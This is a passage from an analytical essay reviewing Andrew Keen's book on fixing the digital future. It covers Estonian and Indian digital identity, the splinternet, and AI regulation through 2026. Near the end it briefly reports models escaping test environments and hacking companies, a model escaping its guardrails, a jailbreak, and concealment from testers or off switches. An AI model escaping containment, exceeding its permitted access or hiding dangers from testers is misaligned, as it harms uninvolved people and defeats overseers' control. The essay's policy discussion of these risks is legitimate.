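By then nearly four in five residents were using the app or an equivalent token. In February parliament passed a law that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for misuse. The government closed the system in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records in the murder case.

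The government admitted the problem in public and had a law in place within a month, as Keen's supporters could point out. But the law confirmed that the police could use the data, although the government had originally promised that they could not. People kept using the app, but this does not prove that they forgave the government, because from May 2021 they needed it to enter shops, workplaces and schools.

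### India, Russia and the "splinternet"

India's Aadhaar scheme gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. Keen told Literary Hub that it gives the country's poorest people a verifiable identity for the first time. The sharpest criticism of his reporting, which concerns this part of the book, came from Apar Gupta, who was a lawyer in the court case over Aadhaar and acknowledges his bias. In a Goodreads review, he accused Keen of "lazy policy tourism" and objected that Keen treats Aadhaar and the Estonian card as equivalents, even though poor Indians needed Aadhaar to get food rations and pensions while the country still had no data protection law.

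The Supreme Court accepted part of the critics' case. On 26 September 2018 it upheld Aadhaar by four judges to one and let the government require it for welfare benefits and tax returns. But it struck down the provision that let private companies, such as banks and phone companies, demand the number. In 2019 Parliament let them accept it from customers who offered it voluntarily, and new rules in January 2025 widened private use again. India passed a data protection law only in 2023 and issued the rules to put it into effect in November 2025.

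Keen presents Russia as Estonia's opposite because it spreads untruth while Estonia guarantees trustworthy data. The threat from Russia also helps explain why Estonia digitised and why it advertises this so energetically. Drechsler, a professor of governance in Tallinn, argues that Estonians hope fame will make their country harder to invade. Estonia also keeps copies of vital state records abroad so that its government could keep working if the country were occupied.

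Keen concludes from these differences that the internet is becoming a "splinternet", a set of networks that follow local interests and cultures, and that this is mostly good. He excludes Russia and China from his approval, but the word covers two different things. Estonia has its own public services and the EU has its own privacy rules, yet both remain on the same internet as everyone else. X-Road runs over the public internet, and its core code is open for others to use. Russia has cut its citizens off from foreign services, blocking Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, and since September 2025 it has required new phones to come with a state-backed messaging app. Keen could have made his argument for local rules and products without the word "splinternet".

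Keen's warning about China was partly wrong. In his Engelsberg essay, he expected a national system by 2020 that would rank individuals by their online data. China blacklists people who defy court orders, and some cities have tried scoring their residents, but the country never introduced a single national score.

### What Keen's interviews can show

Keen mostly talked to people who had built these systems or stood to gain from them. The Portland Book Review noted how often he interviewed government officials and start-up entrepreneurs. Such people can explain how a system is supposed to work and what its designers wanted, but they are poor sources on whether it is popular. Keen reports that everyone he spoke to in Estonia agreed about the importance of trust, which mainly reflects whom he chose to interview. Gupta adds that Keen did not vet some of his interviewees. One Indian advocate of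 Aadhaar had publicly apologised for running fake Twitter accounts against digital rights activists.

Drechsler makes a similar complaint about foreign coverage of Estonia. He lists the headline on Keen's extract, which calls Estonia's e-government the most advanced in the world, among several untrue claims, because Estonia led none of the standard overall rankings. It ranked sixteenth in the United Nations survey of 2018 but had risen to second by 2024, behind Denmark and just ahead of Singapore.

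Keen saw some of this himself, writing that Estonian officials had "drunk the Kool-Aid" and that many ordinary people were indifferent to the project. Drechsler quotes that passage as an admission from one of the country's "less critical friends". The passage is among the most useful in Keen's account, and the book would have been better if he had talked to a few more of the people who were indifferent.

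### Trust, and the advantages of being small

Keen believes that Estonia's system creates trust, and cites a 2014 study in which 51% of Estonians trusted their government, against an EU average of 29%. This single comparison cannot show whether the system or the trust came first. Writing in 2018, Drechsler points to OECD figures in which trust in Estonia's government had declined over the previous decade to under 40%, below the average of the countries measured. Digital services were spreading during the same period, so the decline weakens the claim that they produce trust. It does not prove that they failed to help, because recessions and scandals also affect trust.

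Drechsler thinks Estonia started with an absence of fear. After centuries of foreign rule, Estonians saw the state as a tool of their own nation and did not expect it to harm them, whereas many Germans worry about what a state might do with their data. In Singapore, he argues, real trust in a capable civil service came first. On this account, confidence in government, or at least a lack of fear, makes digital government possible, and good service then helps to preserve that confidence. The card crisis fits this explanation, since Estonians already used the services daily, the repair was easy, and they carried on.

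Estonia's model may be hard to export to countries where people fear the state. Keen answers, in his book and interviews, that small countries matter because they are freer to experiment, and larger ones can copy what works. Estonia's history supports the point about experimenting. Around 2000 its prime minister, Mart Laar, let his adviser Linnar Viik act almost like an independent minister, which would be difficult in a federal state with dozens of competing agencies. Keen also says that Estonia could start afresh because Soviet officials had left a vacuum. Drechsler replies that the country had been training engineers since the 1960s, so another small state could not count on the same start.

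Other countries have copied Estonia's software more than its social contract. Matsenas, in *Analysis of Dynamic National Data Exchange Networks*, lists Finland, Iceland and the Faroe Islands as other national users of X-Road, but together with Estonia they have only about 7 million people. Ukraine is a stronger test of Keen's claim because it is many times larger than Estonia and its people had much less reason to trust officials. Yet it built a data exchange on the Estonian model with Estonian help, and more than 20 million Ukrainians now use Diia, the government app that draws on that exchange.

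## Artificial intelligence in the book, in Keen's later views and in policy by 2026

*How to Fix the Future* has no chapter on artificial intelligence. Keen treats AI mainly as a threat to jobs and a source of power for the companies that own it, so it comes up in his arguments for a guaranteed minimum income and for schools that teach what algorithms cannot do. According to Roberts, Keen also recounts predictions that an explosion in AI "could soon snuff out humanity".

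Keen did not share this fear. In May 2018 Matthews cited the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's view that computers do not originate ideas, and asked whether people would remain the only ones with goals. Keen replied that computers with agency would be "our final invention", because they would enslave us, but he assumed that this would not happen, "certainly not for a few generations". He added that the book was not really about that and that he was not technologically literate enough to judge. If so, he had little reason to say the danger was generations away.

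### Keen's views since 2018

Keen has not written a book about AI, but he discusses it on his daily interview show, Keen On America, most often with Keith Teare, an entrepreneur who publishes the technology newsletter That Was The Week. Teare is an optimist and Keen mostly questions him, so Keen expresses more doubts than proposals on the show. In a February 2025 episode (Keen On America, 2025), Keen said that he was increasingly using AI to summarise the conversations. His first-person introductions are therefore better evidence of his opinions than the accompanying lists of "takeaways".

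Keen and Teare often repeat the dispute between Thomas More and Martin Luther from the start of Keen's book. In one episode Keen calls Teare a "techno-determinist" who thinks $3 trillion of investment in AI is "predestined", and counts himself among the "traditional tech naysayers". In Keen On's *Let's Just Say It Out Loud*, from spring 2026, Teare says that AI is not dangerous, and Keen is "certainly not so sure". In May Teare looked forward to a future in which government is almost invisible and nobody needs to work, whereas More's Utopians all work six hours a day. Keen's reply to Teare became the title of Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026).

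Keen also has doubts about the alarmists. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that fear of an AI apocalypse is a moral panic. Keen was unconvinced but admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd". He is still one of "the maybes", as he called himself in 2018.

Keen takes clearer positions when the argument is about political power. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the US Department of War use the company's best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Teare thought a supplier should not set government policy. According to the notes to *Is Anthropic Wrong?*, Keen was more sympathetic to Amodei and saw the refusal as a political stand against President Trump.

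In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could sell their most advanced models only to customers the government approved. Teare considered this payback for more than a year of exaggerated warnings, which he thought the companies had issued to get rules that would hold back competitors. Keen noted in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!* that the arrangement was voluntary only "for now, at least". He was more interested in a rumour that OpenAI had offered the government a 50% stake in a sovereign wealth fund, and thought public investment in AI might not be a bad form of payback.

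That month Teare also proposed an AI institute modelled on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Keen doubted the idea and asked for new politics and innovation instead. His doubt was reasonable, because ICANN's influence comes from every network needing the same directory of names, while a company can train a model without consulting any shared registry. New politics and innovation are close to two of Keen's own tools, though "new politics" is more an aspiration than a policy.

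By September Keen was taking the possibility of catastrophe more seriously. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jacob Coxon's resignation over the dangers of AI had gone viral. In the same week, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. About 1,600 episodes earlier, Keen and Teare had discussed the "absurdity" of pausing generative AI. Teare now argued that banning an AI that improved itself was the only logical response if people could not control it, and that otherwise the companies should stop raising the alarm.

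Keen (2026), in *Shut Up or Shut Down?*, did not disagree with this logic but answered that the real world is "forever half-pregnant". He wrote that the American economy depended on investment in AI and on Anthropic's coming stock-market flotation. According to the episode's summary, he thought only "an AI 9/11 or COVID event" would shut anything down. Teare called the chain of events needed for AI to threaten humanity "fantastical", and Keen replied that people could once have said the same of flying hijacked planes into the World Trade Center.

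Keen has been right so far about the economics. By 20 November Anthropic had gone public and become one of the world's largest companies, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*.

Keen has not settled on a view of what AI is. In *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?*, Keen (2026) suggested to the critic Adam Kirsch that, in AI, people had built the aliens they were looking for. Two months later, in *An AI Communion of Saints*, an episode about Americans who use ChatGPT to contact spirits, Keen (2026) suspected that AI was "a digital replica of traditional faith".

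### The five tools beside recent AI policy

Nobody has shown that Keen's book influenced AI policy, but his tools offer a way to compare what governments, companies and citizens have done.

Europe again regulated first. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and requires safeguards for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them, and those that make the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

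The EU has also retreated on AI regulation. In February 2025 it dropped a planned directive on liability for AI, and that November the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. The show's summary of the February 2025 episode attributes the dropping of the directive to a speech in Paris by the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, who said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The speech is unlikely to have been the cause, because the Commission adopted the work programme containing the withdrawal on the same day. In the episode, Teare treated the speech as a symptom of a wider change of mood, but Keen doubted that the mood had changed and told him that Palo Alto had always thought this way.

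The United States, which Keen expected to catch up with Europe, has moved more abruptly. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to thirty days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic shut down its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration blamed a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that it had learned of from Amazon. It also complained that Amodei had not taken the matter seriously enough, according to the newsletter *AI #173*. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. In October a Lawfare analysis called the result a de facto licensing system.

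This differs from the level playing field that Margrethe Vestager described to Keen. In Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* (2026), John Borthwick, whose five-point plan appears in Keen's book, discussed the related danger that established companies could use talk of safety to shape the rules in their favour. The June order counts against the simplest version of this theory, since it hurt one of the companies that supposedly wanted such rules. A strict licensing system could still favour firms that can afford lawyers and testing laboratories.

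Competitive innovation has gone better in AI than it did for the German browser makers in Keen's book. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its users do not depend on the company that trained it. Teare told Keen in September that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, were about a year behind the American leaders. He still expected open source to win because it eventually spreads everywhere, as the free operating system Linux has in cloud computing.

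Keen expected his tools to support each other, but innovations such as open-weight models can undermine regulation. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers' access to it on request or in a crisis, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Companies cannot do this to an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied to their own machines.

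On social responsibility, AI companies have accepted more scrutiny than the social networks of 2018 did. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Such access is a much stronger check than the Hippocratic oath that Keen found unrealistic, because outsiders can see what a company is doing. Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas the AI companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them.

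The leaders give up nothing by calling for a slowdown until they slow down. Teare suspected that they wanted rules to contain open-source competitors. He also rejected the idea behind this tool, saying in Keen's *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot* that he does not look to companies "to be moral guides". Jeff Jarvis, who debated Keen in 2007, is harsher. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026), he argues that the real doomers are technologists who claim that their product could destroy humanity and that they should therefore control it.

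Keen had more faith in people inside the industry. In 2019 he told Mahajan that technology companies contained "the believers and the book-keepers", but also enough troubled employees to make a difference. Coxon's resignation attracted useful attention, but a company can replace someone who leaves.

Worker and consumer choice has had the least effect. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT still grew from 100 million weekly users that November to more than 800 million in October 2025. Someone who refuses to use AI may fall behind at work without slowing its development. Keen, himself an employer, told Teare that with AI he did not need a large editorial staff.

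Voters have had more influence than consumers. Jarvis agrees with Politico that "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" united against AI companies and their data centres in the November midterm elections. This opposition fits "citizen engagement", the name Keen later gave to one of his tools, better than his original advice to pay for online services.

In education, the closest match is Estonia's AI Leap, a programme begun in September 2025 to give AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and train 3,000 teachers. Its name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. Keen wants schools to teach creativity and empathy. Chatbots could help with that, or pupils could rely on them instead of thinking for themselves.

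Mikko Ketovuori, who trains teachers in Finland, told Keen in September 2026 that Americans who admire Finnish schools should "look to Estonia". He was responding to new results from PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds. Pupils took those tests in spring 2025, before Estonia's AI Leap programme began, so the results are not evidence that the programme works. AI Leap relies on OpenAI for some of its tools, which makes Estonia dependent on a foreign supplier, as it once was for its identity cards.

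### Pace, irreversible harm and machine agency

Keen's timetable of a generation or two looks far too slow for AI. He told Mahajan that many of the major problems of industrial capitalism took 50 to 100 years to confront. Yet in July 2026 he remarked in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith* that a week is "an age in AI time", because Teare had used AI to write a book since their previous show.

In Keen's defence, the first useful measures usually come long before a problem is fully fixed. Congress passed the car-safety law less than a year after Ralph Nader's book, and the Commerce Department shut down two AI models in one evening. Keen also proposed slowing the machines slightly while people catch up, which is roughly what the company leaders requested in September. But quick measures help only if they are good. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and in early November the administration was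 still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

A more serious problem is that in Keen's precedents, society survived the harm and could learn from it and pass laws. Americans could count the dead on their roads, and reformers could see children working in factories. A catastrophe that killed most people, or gave a small group permanent control over everyone else, would leave no such opportunity. Keen's forecast that only an AI version of 9/11 or COVID would shut anything down follows the same pattern of waiting for disaster, which is dangerous if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

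Societies sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the US government issued safety guidelines in 1976. This is a better precedent for AI than cars are, but the biologists were a small group who depended largely on public grants, whereas AI companies are competing for enormous profits. Smaller accidents can also serve as warnings. Lieu presented his kill-switch bill as a response to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails. Testers try to find such failures before a model is released, but they can find only the dangers that they think to look for and that the model does not conceal.

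Keen's idea of agency covers people and the companies that take control away from them, but not systems that pursue their own goals, a possibility he set aside in 2018. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of their test environments and hacked several companies, days after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, as Battelle describes in *RoundUps*. These incidents do not prove that the models had independent goals, since a model may pursue an assigned task in ways its testers did not intend, but they did affect people at the hacked companies who had not chosen to take part.

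Several critics argue that attention should stay on people. Teare told Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution that "the dangers are human, not AI", in Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*. Jerry Kaplan also rejects the doomers' case in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, attributes the harm to the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI, not to progress in AI itself.

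Keen does not need to go as far as Teare. Even if a system develops goals of its own, people decide whether to build it, what to connect it to and how much testing to demand, and the law can hold them responsible. Keen defines agency as controlling your own fate, and that definition applies whether a company or a machine has taken the control away. His remedies are harder to apply to a system with its own goals. Consumers cannot put pressure on a system that does not need customers, and a law requiring an off switch is useful only if engineers can build one that the system cannot evade. The five tools do not include research into building such a switch, unless it counts as competitive innovation, which Keen meant for entrepreneurs with better products to sell.
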